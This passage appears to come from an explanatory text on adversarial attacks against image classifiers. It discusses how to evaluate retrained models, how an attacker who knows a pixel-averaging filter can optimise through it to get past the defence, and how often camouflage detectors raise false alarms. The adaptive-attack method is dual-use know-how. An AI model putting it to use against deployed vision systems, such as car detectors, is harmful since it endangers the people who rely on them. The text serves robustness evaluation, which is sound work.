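The evaluation needs the same care as for Jain and colleagues' classifiers. ImageNet-V contains viewpoints chosen to fool ResNet-50, so a retrained classifier could score higher on it and still misclassify objects from other viewpoints. A new search against the retrained classifier would test for this. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also matters, because a classifier that uses much of its capacity on the undersides of cars may become worse at recognising cars from the side.

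The scheme could extend to vision-language models, with the loss measuring how well an image matches its correct description. But these models recognise far more than a fixed list of classes. Training on 3D models of cars and chairs might improve performance only on those objects, so the test should include kinds of object absent from training.

### Defences and attackers who know them

A defence can also clean up a model's input instead of changing the model. *RenderBender* lists robust defences against differentiable rendering attacks as a priority for future research. The two defences that Hull and colleagues tried against ComplicitSplat recovered only a small share of the lost detections on average.

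An attacker who knows that a program D filters each image before the model sees it can include the filter in the search:

minimise over Φ: E_c[L(f(D(r(Φ, c))))]

Suppose the filter replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average. A fine pattern that brightens one pixel by 0.1 and darkens the other by 0.1 disappears, so the defence appears to stop an old attack. The new search follows the gradient through the filter, which is the same for both pixels, so it brightens or darkens them together. This produces broad patches that pass through the filter. If the filter makes random choices, the attacker can average over them, as EoT averages over camera angles.

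A fair test of a defence therefore has to measure the model's accuracy on ordinary scenes, on scenes from an old attack and on scenes from an attack that includes the defence. The last two accuracies differed considerably for the retrained ResNet-50.

Some defences raise an alarm instead of correcting the output, and false alarms on ordinary scenes can make them impractical. Suppose one car in 100,000 carries adversarial camouflage. If a detector of suspicious paint catches every such car but also flags 1% of ordinary cars, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack.
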